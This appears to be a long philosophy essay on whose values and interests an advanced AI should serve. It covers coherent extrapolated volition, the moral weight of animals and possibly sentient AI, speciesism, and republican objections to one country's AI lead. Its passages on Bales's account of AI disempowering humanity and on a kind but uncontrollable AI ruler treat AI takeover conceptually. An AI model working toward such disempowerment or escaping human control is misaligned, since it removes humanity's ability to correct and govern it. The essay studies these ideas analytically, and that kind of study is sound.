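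The way an AI combines people's wishes can still lead to terrible outcomes. In 2023 Yudkowsky accepted an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one proposed method. Under this method, everybody bargains knowing that a randomly chosen person will become dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to put everyone else through hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without a deal, the others face a 99 percent chance of heaven (+1) and a 1 percent chance of hell (−100), which averages −0.01. They would be better off giving the 1 percent nearly everything in return for being left alone, so the cruellest people could get most of the future even though everyone had an equal chance of power.

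### Whether CEV is neutral between cultures

Yudkowsky tests for neutrality with a story about al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build a safe superintelligence and humble enough to fear misusing it. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew doing the same job. They cannot expect him to follow the Qur'an, so they advise him to include everyone and to extrapolate far enough for people to outgrow their errors. Fairness then requires them to take their own advice. Yudkowsky says he follows the same rule by asking what he would want the terrorists to do in his place.

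This is a good argument against programming in one culture's commandments. But it shows only that CEV is a fair procedure, and a fair procedure can favour some cultures over others.

One reason is that CEV counts individuals. China and India together have more than a third of the world's population and would get more than a third of the weight, whereas each has one vote out of 193 in the UN General Assembly. Someone who thinks that peoples, rather than individuals, should count equally would not regard a headcount as neutral. A commenter on the Arbital page lists other possible rules, such as equal weight for everyone who has ever lived or weight in proportion to current influence, and doubts that equal weight for living people is obvious enough that everyone would settle on it.

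Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) also assumes that reflection improves people's values. A devout believer might think that obedience matters more than independent judgement, and that a cleverer version of herself would just be better at explaining away God's commands. Yudkowsky replies that if her religion is true, people who knew more would come to accept it. But if it is false, her extrapolated self would stop believing, and she may not regard that person as her representative. The terrorists in Yudkowsky's example agree to CEV because they expect Islam to win, and he jokes that he would rather they did not find out that everyone ends up an atheist. Their agreement differs from that of the physicists, who agree beforehand to accept whatever the experiment shows.

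Even CEV's rule for disagreements favours some people. Where people's wishes do not converge, CEV lets them choose for themselves, as with pizza toppings. This suits liberals better than people who think a community should enforce virtue.

These problems don't make CEV worse than letting a government or company load its own values into an AI. CEV would still give a farmer in Henan as much say as a programmer in San Francisco, which no existing arrangement does.

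### Why CEV stops at humans

Yudkowsky also considers what would happen if most people turned out to be selfish even after reflection. They might vote to let anyone who owns a computer do anything with it, including creating and torturing innocent sentient beings, because the rule would harm none of the voters. He calls this a real possibility but would not rewrite CEV to exclude it, because then the programmers would be ruling everyone else. He would allow the programmers only an off switch.

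The Arbital account adds a more elaborate safeguard. The AI would also extrapolate the wishes of the people who contributed to building it, and they could veto the result for humanity as a whole. If they did, the AI would try again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power, and the contributors could veto that result too. This might protect the tortured beings, but it makes CEV less neutral because a small group can overrule everyone else.

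A simpler solution might be to include those beings from the start. Yudkowsky would begin with living humans and let them decide whether to admit others, such as chimpanzees. He gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out:

- People might be wrong to think that animals matter, and reflection would correct them if they were wrong to think the opposite.
- Animals might have horrifying wishes if an AI made them intelligent and powerful.
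- Animals are not funding the project or allowing it to go ahead, and they will not fight over being left out.

Yudkowsky admits that the first two reasons would equally justify the programmers in extrapolating only themselves. So he has to rely on the third, which is about who has the power to cause trouble. But he also includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, partly because ignoring powerless living people would be unkind. Adviser C can ask why the same reason doesn't apply to pigs, which are also powerless.

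Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* compares excluding non-humans from CEV to excluding some humans. An AI that followed only the reflective wishes of men, or of one company's chief executive, might still treat everyone well, because those people might come to care about everyone. Most of us would still reject the plan, because those left out would depend entirely on the kindness of those included. Moret thinks animals and digital minds would be in an even worse position under CEV, given how humans already treat farmed animals. An AI that served only humans might spread wild animal suffering to other planets or run vast simulations full of suffering beings. He proposes a "sentientist" version that directly includes the interests of all sentient beings, although he accepts that other considerations might outweigh his reasons for it.

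A hen that knew more and thought faster would hardly be a hen any more, so it is unclear whose wishes the AI would be following. Moret's argument does not depend on solving this problem, because an AI could give weight to a hen's interest in avoiding pain without working out what she would want if she knew more and thought faster. This is close to "moral alignment", which means aiming AI at the good of all sentient beings instead of at human values. *Moral alignment* attributes the idea to Ronen Bar.

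Human reflection might lead to concern for all sentient beings by itself. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, Michael Dickens (2026) recalls that a decade ago he was fairly confident CEV would include this concern, but he is no longer sure. A utilitarian critique titled *CEV* argues that choosing whose minds to extrapolate already puts the designer's values into the result. This is right, but it is just as true of Moret's proposal, because nobody can design such an AI without first deciding whether animals count.

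### The charge of speciesism

Singer calls the usual priority given to humans a prejudice. *Science and Speciesism* quotes his definition of speciesism as a bias in favour of one's own species and against others, and contrasts it with the principle that comparable interests deserve equal consideration. Singer argues that if intelligence gives humans priority, then newborn babies and people with severe mental disabilities should lose it, because some pigs are at least as intelligent. If the reason is simply membership of the species, it looks as arbitrary as membership of a race.

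Ordinary attitudes do not follow a consistent principle. The psychologist Lucius Caviola observes that people value dogs above pigs, horses above cows, and humans far above all of them. But this inconsistency could just mean that people are bad at applying a reasonable preference for humans.

Bernard Williams defended that preference in "The Human Prejudice". Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains that Williams began by denying that humans, or anything else, are important to the universe, because things are important only to somebody. Williams held that human beings matter more to us, and that people ordinarily act on the reason "it's a human being" without needing a deeper one. Singer can reply that what matters is sentience or self-awareness, but Williams would then ask why those properties matter. If Singer answers that we care about them, we also care about being human. If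 he answers that they are better in themselves, he is relying on the kind of cosmic importance that Williams rejects.

Williams imagines aliens, wiser and kinder than us, who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thinks humans could reasonably resist out of loyalty to their species, as a people might defend its culture against a conqueror. Someone who recognises only impartial reasons might have to help the aliens.

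Grau reports that the philosopher Julian Savulescu replies that racists could also treat "he is one of us" as a basic reason and refuse to justify it further. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work. Racists have usually offered false justifications, such as claims about intelligence, while most people who favour humans feel no need to offer any. That difference is real, but it does not show that favouring humans is right, because a prejudice is not justified by being left undefended.

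Savulescu's other, stronger objection is that one can think suffering is bad without supposing that the universe cares. Lecture notes titled *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that "humans are more important" and "humans are not more important" are both judgements that humans make from a human point of view. So although Williams shows that Singer's view has no cosmic support, his own view has none either.

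Even if loyalty to the species is a good reason, it must have limits, as McMahan thinks loyalty to family and country does. It might permit us to rescue a human before a pig, but keeping the pig in misery to make bacon cheaper would need a much stronger argument. Williams himself thought that human sympathy could extend to animals, and Grau, who defends him, finds the case against factory farming utterly convincing.

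Shelly Kagan looks for a position between the two. He disputes Singer's charge in an interview with the podcast Philosophy Bites (2015) and sets out an alternative in the article "What's Wrong with Speciesism?" (2016). He argues that people who favour humans after careful thought are relying on a moral intuition, but so is Singer when he says that sentience matters. Kagan suggests that most people actually favour persons, meaning beings that are rational and aware of themselves over time. They extend some of this concern to a human with a severe mental disability because she could have been a person. Kagan calls this view modal personism and is not confident that it can be defended.

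Shelly Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) that moral status comes in degrees. A chicken might count for less than a person because it feels less, or because the same amount of pain matters less when a chicken feels it. Kagan accepts both reasons, whereas Peter Singer would take the first into account but denies the second.

Kagan's critics ask why it should matter that someone could have been a person if she never was one. Someone who adopts his view to protect human priority could also end up losing it. If richer mental lives give humans a higher status than chickens, an AI with a far richer mental life than ours might have a higher status than humans.

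### Counting minds that may not feel

Adviser C also has to deal with uncertainty, since nobody knows whether a shrimp or a computer program can feel. A common method uses three estimates: the probability *p* that the being is sentient, its capacity for welfare *c* if it is (how good or bad its life can get, with a human's capacity set at 1), and the number of such beings, *N*. The expected weight of the group is

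*p* × *c* × *N*.

For chickens, suppose that *p* is 80 percent, *c* is 0.1, and about 25 billion are alive at any time. Together they would count as much as 2 billion humans. This figure measures how much could be at stake in how we treat them, not whether their lives are good or bad.

Suppose companies eventually run a trillion copies of an AI system. The system has only a 1 percent chance of being able to feel, but if it can, each copy has as much capacity for welfare as a human. Weighted by that chance, the copies count as much as 10 billion humans, which is more than everyone alive. If they think ten times as fast as we do, and so have ten years of experience in each calendar year, a probability of 0.1 percent gives the same result.

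In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds could become very numerous and could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. Software is quick to copy, may run much faster than a brain and may need few resources. Designers might also give it pleasures more intense than ours. Shulman and Bostrom call beings that get this much more from resources "super-beneficiaries". If resources should go wherever they do the most good, such beings could have a claim to nearly all of them.

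Insects can outweigh humans even without counting computers. A common estimate is that 10 quintillion insects are alive. If each has a 1 percent chance of being sentient and one hundred-thousandth of a human's capacity for welfare, insects together count as much as a trillion people, or about 120 times the human population. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, uses the term "rebugnant conclusion" for the idea that a vast population of tiny minds could outweigh humans.

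Jeff Sebo does not think we should ignore every being whose sentience is uncertain. He and Robert Long argued in 2023 that a being deserves some moral consideration if it has at least a one in 1,000 chance of being sentient, and that some AI systems would probably pass this test by 2030. In *The Moral Circle* (2025), he argues that we should extend consideration to a great many animals and perhaps AI systems, and stop assuming that humans always take priority. Beings that deserve some consideration need not get equal weight, though, and people can look after themselves first when they would otherwise be unable to help anyone.

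A probability threshold makes the problem more manageable but produces strange results near the cutoff. If the threshold were one in 1,000, a single system with a one in 999 chance of being sentient would count, but a trillion systems that each had a one in 1,001 chance would not.

If the trillion copies are alike, either all of them feel or none do. The phrase "ten billion expected humans" can also mislead because it suggests that some feel and others do not. If society makes sacrifices for the copies, there is a 99 percent chance that it does so for nothing, and if it doesn't, there is a 1 percent chance that it neglects a trillion minds. Someone who dislikes large gambles may treat that differently from a certainty of 10 billion minds.

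The writer Brian Tomasik has described another puzzle, which comes from uncertainty about capacity. Suppose a chicken's capacity is equally likely to be 1 percent of a human's or the same as a human's. If we set a human's value at 1, a chicken's average value is 0.505. If we set a chicken's value at 1 instead, a human is worth either 100 or 1, which averages 50.5, so a chicken is worth about 0.02 of a human. The two answers differ by a factor of about 25, although only the unit has changed. Adviser C should do the calculation both ways before she trusts a result.

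Evidence about AI sentience remains thin. In early 2025, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that such systems would exist by 2030 and a 65 percent chance by 2100. Many expected the systems' combined capacity for welfare to match that of billions of humans within a decade of the first one. These estimates may be too high because some of the experts study digital minds professionally, and people who think digital minds are a hopeless idea rarely choose that career.

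Asking an AI whether it has feelings does not help much, because an AI that learned from human writing will talk about feelings whether or not it has any. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried a better test in 2025. He inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. This suggests that models have some limited access to their own internal states, but so does a simple device like a thermostat, so the result leaves open whether the model has experiences. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) still lists among its research topics how strict the criteria for consciousness should be and how to measure welfare.

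When the evidence is this weak, minor precautions are easier to defend than large sacrifices. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, while saying that it was deeply uncertain whether they had any moral status. The measure barely inconvenienced users. Adviser B could accept it even if she thought the chance of sentience was tiny, provided she counted AI systems at all.

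### Three cases in which the views part

Advisers B and C often agree, because war and loss of control could be terrible for nearly everyone. They disagree when humans benefit at the expense of other sentient beings.

Suppose an AI system lets factory farms pack chickens more tightly and sell the meat for less. Each of the 8.24 billion humans gains 1 percent of a human's full capacity for welfare, for a total of 82 million units. Each chicken loses 20 percent of a chicken's capacity. On the estimates above, the chickens have a combined capacity of 2 billion units, so they lose 400 million.

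Adviser B approves the plan, unless crowding the birds would spread disease or upset enough people. Adviser C rejects it because the chickens' loss is nearly five times the human gain. If someone with Kagan's view gave a chicken's welfare a tenth of the status of a person's, the loss would count as only 40 million and the plan would pass. It would fail if a chicken's status were above about a fifth of a person's. MacAskill thinks the suffering on factory farms may already outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. This helps explain why adviser C scored a future led by either country at only 10 out of 100.

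**Ownership of sentient AI.** A company owns a million AI workers that can feel. They make goods cheaper for everyone, and the company deletes them when they finish. Adviser B sees the workers only as productive machines. She might still want them to have some rights to keep humans safe, because the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems that can own property and make contracts have more reason to cooperate with people. But she would drop those rights if they stopped being useful to humans.

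Adviser C has to know what the workers' lives are like. Her answer is easy if the workers are miserable, but harder if the company designed them to love their work, because the three theories of wellbeing that MacAskill describes do not all agree about that case. The workers are doing well if wellbeing is pleasant experience or getting what you want, but their lives may be poor if it also requires goods such as knowledge and friendship. Even a happy worker may be wronged if owning a being with moral status is wrong in itself, or if deleting it is a kind of death. So two sentientists could disagree about whether to allow the company's business.

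**A future in which humans are a small minority.** If 8.24 billion people share the world with a trillion digital minds, humans are less than 1 percent of the population. Giving each mind one vote would let the digital minds decide everything. MacAskill notes that anyone who thinks human values are distinctively important might see this as the loss of nearly everything worthwhile. Adviser B can object without making so strong a claim, because she considers a future that is bad for humans to be bad even if it is wonderful for a trillion digital minds. Adviser C could call the same future excellent, but even she has a reason not to count votes this way, because a candidate who could copy digital supporters overnight could win any election.

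Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the two views may conflict less over resources than over votes. If super-beneficiaries got 99.99 percent of all resources and humans got 0.01 percent, the super-beneficiaries would give up almost nothing. If AI had also made the world a million times richer, the human share would be 100 times what humanity has today. Advisers B and C could both be very happy with that split.

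However, the arrangement works only if the growth comes first. In a world only twice as rich as ours, a 0.01 percent share would leave humans destitute, and giving more to one side would mean giving less to the other. A government dividing limited electricity between hospitals and a data centre of possibly sentient minds would still have to choose a value for *p*.

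## Whether unequal power is bad in itself

Advisers A, B and C have so far scored each future by how well the beings they care about live in it. Imagine that one country's AI could shut down every other country's power grids and banks, and the others could not prevent this or strike back. The country never uses this ability or threatens to, and everyone lives exactly as well as before. None of the advisers' scores would change, yet many people would feel that the other countries' citizens had lost something.

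A welfarist, who thinks that a future is good or bad only because of how well the lives in it go, says that people at the mercy of a country that hasn't used its power have lost nothing yet. She may fear that the country will use its power one day, or that people will worry about it, but those are objections to the effects of the power. Republicans (in the tradition going back to ancient Rome, not the American party) think that being at someone's mercy is a wrong even if that person never acts. Relational egalitarians, who think that equality is mainly about how people stand towards one another, agree with the republicans.

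Each of the three advisers could take either side on whether unequal power is bad in itself. Adviser A might want her compatriots to live well, or she might care above all that no foreign government can coerce them. Adviser C might care only about how hens feel, or she might think that even the kindest farmer should not have absolute power over his hens.

### The kind master

The republicans' favourite example of unfreedom is a slave with a kind master. *What Is Republicanism?* (Geopolitique.eu, 2024), an interview with the philosopher Philip Pettit, explains that the Romans considered such a slave unfree simply because he had a master, even if the master never interfered with him. They considered a citizen free because the law protected his most important choices from everybody else.

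Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, calls this kind of freedom non-domination. You have it in a choice to the extent that nobody can intentionally interfere in that choice without your permission or control. Someone can interfere by removing an option, penalizing it, or misleading you about it. So a government that could flood another country's elections with convincing AI-made lies would have a power to interfere, just as if it could blockade that country's ports.

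Someone who wants pleasure needs only for things to actually go well, whereas non-domination requires that you would still be safe if other people became hostile or you wanted something they disliked. Suppose two tenants pay the same rent for identical flats, and neither has ever had trouble with a landlord. One has a ten-year lease, while the other's landlord can evict her tomorrow. Both have been equally comfortable so far, but only the second has a reason to flatter her landlord so that she can keep her home.

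Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. A benevolent despot could protect his subjects from one another well enough for them to pass this test among themselves, but he would still dominate them all, because they would depend on his goodwill. Pettit thinks a government avoids dominating its citizens only if they jointly control the terms on which it acts. If they do, and it builds a prison near your home, you can see the decision as bad luck and need not suspect that somebody in power is against you.

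### Standing as equals

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson complained that egalitarian philosophers had become so absorbed in who gets what that some were defending public support for able-bodied surfers who refused to work. In her view, the point of equality is to end relationships in which some people can order others about, look down on them or ignore their interests. A person can face one of these problems without another. An essay published by the American Social Science Research Council gives the example of a woman who married into wealth when the law put wives under their husbands' authority. Other people might have esteemed her far more than a labourer, but she was powerless against her husband.

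An AI company might one day do most of the world's work and pay everyone on Earth the same generous income, set each year by its chief executive. Incomes would be equal, and most people might be richer than they are now. Anderson would still object strongly, because billions of people would depend on one person's decisions.

Niko Kolodny gives a narrower account of what is wrong with unequal power. According to a 2024 review of his book *The Pecking Order* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that people have claims against being below others in a social hierarchy, meaning asymmetries in power, authority or regard. Writing about the book in 2024, Kolodny says that this objection to hierarchy cannot be explained in other terms. He goes through subjects such as discrimination and democracy, argues that the usual explanations leave something out each time, and asks readers to judge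 the cases together rather than offering a single decisive proof.

According to Kolodny's *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (2022), the claim is against being inferior to another "natural individual", meaning a person rather than a state or company. A foreign state can be stronger than yours without any person being above you. But if that state's president, or the head of an AI company, personally commands the systems that could coerce you, that person is above you. Kolodny's account therefore seems to count more heavily against concentration of power than against a national lead. It is less clear what the account implies about an AI that has taken control, because everyone might then be equally powerless. Pettit's account does not have this difficulty if an AI can interfere intentionally in people's choices.

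A welfarist can try to explain these intuitions away. People know from long experience that kind masters can turn cruel, so they may still feel uneasy about a kind master even when told to assume that he will never change. Their unease would then be about risk, and wouldn't be evidence that domination is bad in itself. This is a serious objection to relying on the slave example alone. But risk explains less well why people resent a boss who can dismiss them on a whim even after they have found a better job and have nothing to fear from him.

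### Power over people and power to do things

Whether one group's gain in power is another's loss depends on the kind of power. Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines power-over as the ability to get people to do things they would not otherwise do, and power-to as the capacity to do a broad range of things. Someone who cures cancer may get rich and gain a great deal of power-to, but her patients gain power-to as well.

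Even power-over is not always objectionable. Bales uses the philosopher Amy Allen's example of a basketball coach who decides how his players train and who plays where. The players have agreed to this, and he uses his authority to help them improve. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power-over. Whenever one party dominates, another loses power, but one party can have power-to without another losing power.

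Bales writes about AI systems taking power from humans, but the same distinction applies to countries. If American AI designs better batteries, the United States gains power-to, and China may gain some too by buying or copying them. The United States may or may not also gain power over China. According to Bales, power-to can harm others if acquiring it uses up scarce resources, as when one country buys most of the world's advanced chips, or if its holder uses it to get power over people.

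He also distinguishes domination from two other losses. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, and disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. A kind and supremely powerful AI might incapacitate no one, and even make everyone far more capable in daily life, while disenfranchising them completely.

### When a country's lead dominates foreigners

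Pettit extended non-domination to countries in "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010). Gädeke's *The Domination of States* (2016) summarises his view as being that the international order should protect each people from domination by other states and international bodies, giving it a collective version of the freedom that individuals have. Pettit does not think dominating an organisation is bad in itself. But if a foreign government can dictate what your government does, you and your fellow citizens no longer control it, and the foreign government has power over you through your own country's laws.

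In *What is a Free State?*, Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni likewise argue that people who live in a dominated state are themselves exposed to domination, even if the state is formally independent. In *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?*, Ronzoni (2024) describes countries that hold regular elections while outside pressure settles their most important decisions. Often nobody has to make a threat. If a company might move its factories abroad, a government may weaken its labour laws before the company asks. Similarly, a country whose hospitals and tax offices all run on one foreign country's AI might start voting with that country at the United Nations without ever receiving a demand.

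Pettit limits countries' protection to what he calls sovereign liberties, which are choices that every people can make at the same time. These exclude attacking another people or contributing one-sidedly to a global harm such as climate change. A reckless race to build an AI that nobody could control would probably be excluded for the same reason, so an enforceable ban on such projects need not dominate anyone. But if one state alone decided which projects were reckless, it could stop any rival it liked. Republicans therefore have a reason to want common rules even when they agree that somebody has to stop a project.

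Pettit's "straight-talk test" is met if countries' representatives can speak frankly to one another, without anyone having to beg or being entitled to give orders. He admits it is less vivid than the eyeball test, and that nobody has an exact measure of how much protection is enough.

These pieces give a threshold for judging a lead in AI. A country with such a lead dominates another people when the lead lets it interfere at will in choices that belong to that people. It cannot interfere at will if the other side can impose serious consequences for doing so, for instance by retaliating, calling on allies or enforcing a treaty.

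### A few months, a veto and permanent supremacy

When one large state leads another in AI by a few months, it gets new medicines, software and perhaps weapons a little earlier, but the other state can still refuse its demands and retaliate if it tries force. The United States and China are roughly in this position in late 2026. While this lasts, the United States does not dominate China's citizens, but it would start to if a few months' lead let American systems improve so fast that China could no longer respond.

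The threshold has to be applied to each pair of countries separately, because a lead that leaves China free may not leave a smaller country free. For example, Washington's new licensing rule for foreign data centres with Chinese customers gives the United States some power over the choices of third countries that depend on its chips. Whether that is domination depends on whether those countries could realistically buy chips elsewhere and whether they have any say in the rule.

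If the lead grows enough, the leading state could block certain choices by others, for instance by disabling any large AI system they train. It could not make them adopt its laws, but it would have a veto over what they build. Under the principle of non-domination, this is a wrong from the moment the state gets the veto, but only for the choices the veto covers. If both states could disable each other's systems, neither could use its veto freely, because the other would disable its systems in return.

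Permanent supremacy combines a decisive strategic advantage with lock-in, so the leader can dictate any choice and nobody can ever escape the arrangement. The people under it and their descendants can only hope that their rulers stay kind, whereas people under a veto might hope to develop a defence against it or get it removed by treaty.

For a welfarist, these cases differ in degree. In the table, whose numbers are illustrative, a leader that misused its power would do 10 points of harm with a short lead, 40 with a veto and 100 with permanent supremacy. The expected loss is this harm multiplied by the chance of misuse.

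| Lead | Expected loss if the chance of misuse is 10% | Expected loss if the chance of misuse is 1% | Does the leader dominate the other people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few months | 1 | 0.1 | No, while they can still resist |
| One-sided veto | 4 | 0.4 | Yes, in the choices it covers |
| Permanent supremacy | 10 | 1 | Yes, in everything and with no way out |

If the leader is ten times as trustworthy, the welfarist's losses fall to a tenth. She would then prefer this leader's permanent supremacy, with an expected loss of 1, to a veto held by the less trustworthy leader, with an expected loss of 4. The last column stays the same because it shows what the leader can do. A republican can welcome a more trustworthy leader and still say that the other people are not free.

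The threshold also explains why the effect of a shift in power depends on the starting balance. Suppose that the weaker of two countries can strike back effectively as long as it has at least 15 percent of their combined power. If one country goes from 50 to 55 percent, the other keeps 45 percent and can still resist. But if the same five-point gain takes the stronger country from 83 to 88 percent, the weaker one drops to 12 percent and the stronger one dominates it.

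No single percentage could settle this. A country with very little computing power but a secure nuclear arsenal might be hard to coerce militarily and easy to coerce commercially. Pettit also defines freedom as a matter of degree, so a state just short of the threshold is not perfectly free. But his account must count some level of protection as enough, because otherwise nobody could look others in the eye.

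A welfarist may notice the same threshold because, if leaders misuse power more often when nobody can retaliate, the expected loss will rise steeply between 83 and 88 percent. She will still disagree with the republican about some leads. A short lead may do great harm without dominating anyone if it lets a rich country outbid poorer ones for a new medicine. A very trustworthy state that holds an unused veto may dominate billions of people while doing almost no harm.

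### If the ruler would do more good

Suppose a kind state with permanent supremacy would give the world a welfare score of 90, but the score would be only 70 if several states shared power, because they would quarrel. A welfarist would choose supremacy and ask why anyone should accept a worse life to avoid a power that never hurts them.

Republicans often answer that the ruler might change or have a cruel successor. This is a good reason to doubt the 90, but a welfarist can take it into account too, and it doesn't show whether domination is bad in itself. Pettit's deeper answer is that people who live under a master must keep considering whether their plans will displease him. If they never ask for what he would refuse, nobody will see him interfere, and his record will look better than it is.

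An AI ruler makes the objection harder to answer. If engineers built an AI that governed kindly and could never change its goals, its subjects would have no reason to flatter it or fear its successor. On Pettit's account they would still be unfree, since they could neither instruct the AI nor remove it. The welfarist can ask why its subjects would need this control if the AI always governed better than they would. Perhaps the best reply is that making your own mistakes is part of running your own life. An adult may reasonably refuse to let his parents manage his money even if they would do it better. This reply is less persuasive for a country of a billion voters, since each has almost no influence, although together they can dismiss a government.

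Someone drawn to both views can score a future on welfare and subtract points for domination. In this example, she would reject supremacy if she subtracted more than 20 points. But if sharing power led to a terrible war and a score of 10, she would have to subtract more than 80 to reject supremacy, and few people who care about non-domination think that it outweighs nearly everything else. The theory implies that the deduction is above zero, which a welfarist denies, but it doesn't determine how large the deduction should be.

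### If some inequality is unavoidable

Some differences in power are unavoidable. China will remain stronger than Laos, and every large organisation needs somebody in charge. Kolodny treats it as one of the first questions of politics whether everyone can still have equal standing if a complex society requires some people to have more power and authority. If they couldn't, his objection to hierarchy would count against every complex society.

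But a person can hold more power than others without holding it unchecked. The basketball coach's players can leave the team, and his club can dismiss him. A prime minister has far more power than a bus driver, but the driver can help vote her out, and she has to obey the courts and the law like everyone else. Between states, Pettit asks for secure protection of each people's sovereign liberties. A strong state and a weak one can both have this protection if neither can override the rules.

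A related worry is that non-domination is impossible. Any country could be crushed if all the others combined against it, so perhaps every country is always dominated. Republican theorists can answer that a scattered group has no power to interfere at will until it organises, whereas a state can already act. This seems right, though an alliance with a standing army and a joint command could dominate an outsider just as a single state could.

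The harder problem is who would restrain a state that had already gained supremacy. Alliances and courts work against a modest lead, but they may be useless against an overwhelming one. Some republicans, such as José Luis Martí, favour a decentralised global republic. Ronzoni thinks that separate peoples should agree on strong common institutions without merging into one. Tóth (2025), in *Why Civic Republicanism Remains a Statist Theory*, argues that both sides neglect the traditional republican belief that free institutions depend on virtuous and patriotic citizens, a belief that favours keeping separate states. A world authority strong enough to overrule a superpower would also need to be restrained. Stopping a lead from growing into supremacy is much easier than finding a safe way to govern supremacy afterwards.

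### If the equals are dictators

Two dictators who each control half of the world's AI have equal power, but this does not make their subjects any freer. If equal power between states were good in itself, a world split between two dictators would seem to be better in one respect than a world led by a single democracy.

Pettit doesn't have to accept this, because he values a state's independence only for what it does for its people. In his theory, only states that properly represent their people have a claim against outside domination. Gädeke quotes him as saying it would be "madness" to treat the independence of an oppressive state as an ideal. He even allows that outside control of such a state may sometimes be welcome. Adviser A could use this to argue that her democracy is allowed to dominate an authoritarian rival for the sake of the rival's citizens.

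Gädeke has two objections. The first is that even people under an undemocratic government have the basic power to remake their state. A foreign government that controls the state takes over that power too, so it dominates the people as well as their rulers. The second is that good treatment cannot make up for domination, because domination is an ongoing relationship, not a set of separate acts that could be added up. A foreign government that closes a dictator's prisons does good, but if it can reopen them whenever it likes, the prisoners' safety still depends on its will.

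These objections are stronger against permanent control than against a brief intervention to stop a massacre. Under permanent foreign control, people would lose any chance they had of overthrowing their ruler. That argument is weaker if their own dictator could use AI to make revolt permanently impossible, because they would then be unable to remake their state either way. Even so, the foreign democracy would answer to its own voters, who would not include the people it had freed from the dictator.

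## How much the future's value depends on who holds power

A ruler can dominate people and still let them live well, so objecting to domination doesn't settle how much better life would be under one ruler than another. Advanced AI might make it matter less than it does today who rules, because there could be plenty for everyone no matter who was in charge. But it might also make the choice of ruler matter more, because a ruler with such tools could do almost anything with the future.

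### The surplus argument

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks it would matter very little which country led in AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he points out that Edison and Ford got rich, but electricity and cars did not let one country rule the others. If AI is like those technologies, a country that comes second can copy the leader and catch up. Alexander accepts that even a short lead could be decisive if AI improved itself fast enough, but he expects people to lose control of an AI that changes that quickly, because nobody would have time to correct its faults.

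That leaves the unlikely case in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable and still obeys somebody. Alexander cares a lot about the balance of power between Xi Jinping, Mark Zuckerberg and Biden today, but is not sure he would care in that case. He thinks Xi put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and nobody could revolt against a person who controlled AI that powerful. Disputes about dividing wealth would also matter less if there were enough star systems to go around. Any ruler who was not a sadist could then let everyone enjoy the surplus while giving up almost nothing, and Alexander thinks all three men would meet this low standard.

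If adviser A accepted this argument, she might change her recommendation without giving up the national view. She originally gave a future led by the rival 30 points out of 100 and preferred to speed up. If she now gives it 95, because her compatriots would live almost as well under the rival, speeding up scores 84.5 and negotiating scores 92.75. Negotiating scores higher whenever she gives the rival's future more than about 71 points.

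The surplus argument is convincing about food, housing and medicine. If it costs a ruler a millionth of his wealth to make everyone comfortable, he needs very little kindness to do it. The argument is less convincing about persecution, because governments have also persecuted people for their religion or for living in ways the government thought wicked. A ruler who believes that heretics must convert could keep believing this however rich he became, and AI would make converting them easier.

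A surplus also helps only those the ruler cares about. Factory farming, for example, did not exist in 1900 and grew as people became richer.

Alexander admits that some political questions would remain, such as when people may have children, and is happy to leave them to whatever procedure the winner already uses. But on the total view, the number of people who ever live could matter more than almost anything else a ruler decides.

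### Why the best futures may be a narrow target

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse develop this worry in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best future humanity could realistically reach at 1. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5, meaning it is better than a coin toss between that best future and extinction.

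MacAskill and Moorhouse's test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living at peace on a restored Earth or beyond it, which is roughly what Alexander expects a decent ruler to allow. They argue that this society could still lose most of the achievable value. For example, it might treat digital minds as property, ban some of the best experiences because they seem unnatural, or stay around one star instead of filling galaxies with good lives. Its citizens might never notice these losses, because no one they listen to would complain.

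To show how one mistake could do so much damage, they treat the future's value as the product of several factors. Suppose there are five, such as population size and the treatment of digital minds, and each is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1. The average score on each factor is 0.5, but the average value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.03 on the fifth is worth only about 0.02.

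The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A society wise enough to get one factor right would probably do well on others too. If all five factors always had the same score, the average future would be worth about 0.17, more than five times the original result. If value were the average of the factors instead of their product, the average future would be worth 0.5. The model is also too optimistic in that its values never fall below zero, although a future full of suffering could be worse than extinction. It therefore shows how good futures might be fragile but does not measure how fragile they are.

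A future can also score low without being bleak to live in. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that even today's world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible.

The target is narrower for some values than for others. Satiable values are goals that can be almost fully met with a small share of available resources, such as a safe and comfortable life for everyone now alive. Linear values are goals for which twice the resources are always worth twice as much, such as creating as many happy lives as possible. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so someone with linear values would think a perfect society confined to the Milky Way had achieved about one 20-billionth of what it could. She would also care a great deal about how people used those galaxies, since the best use might be many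 times better than an ordinary good one.

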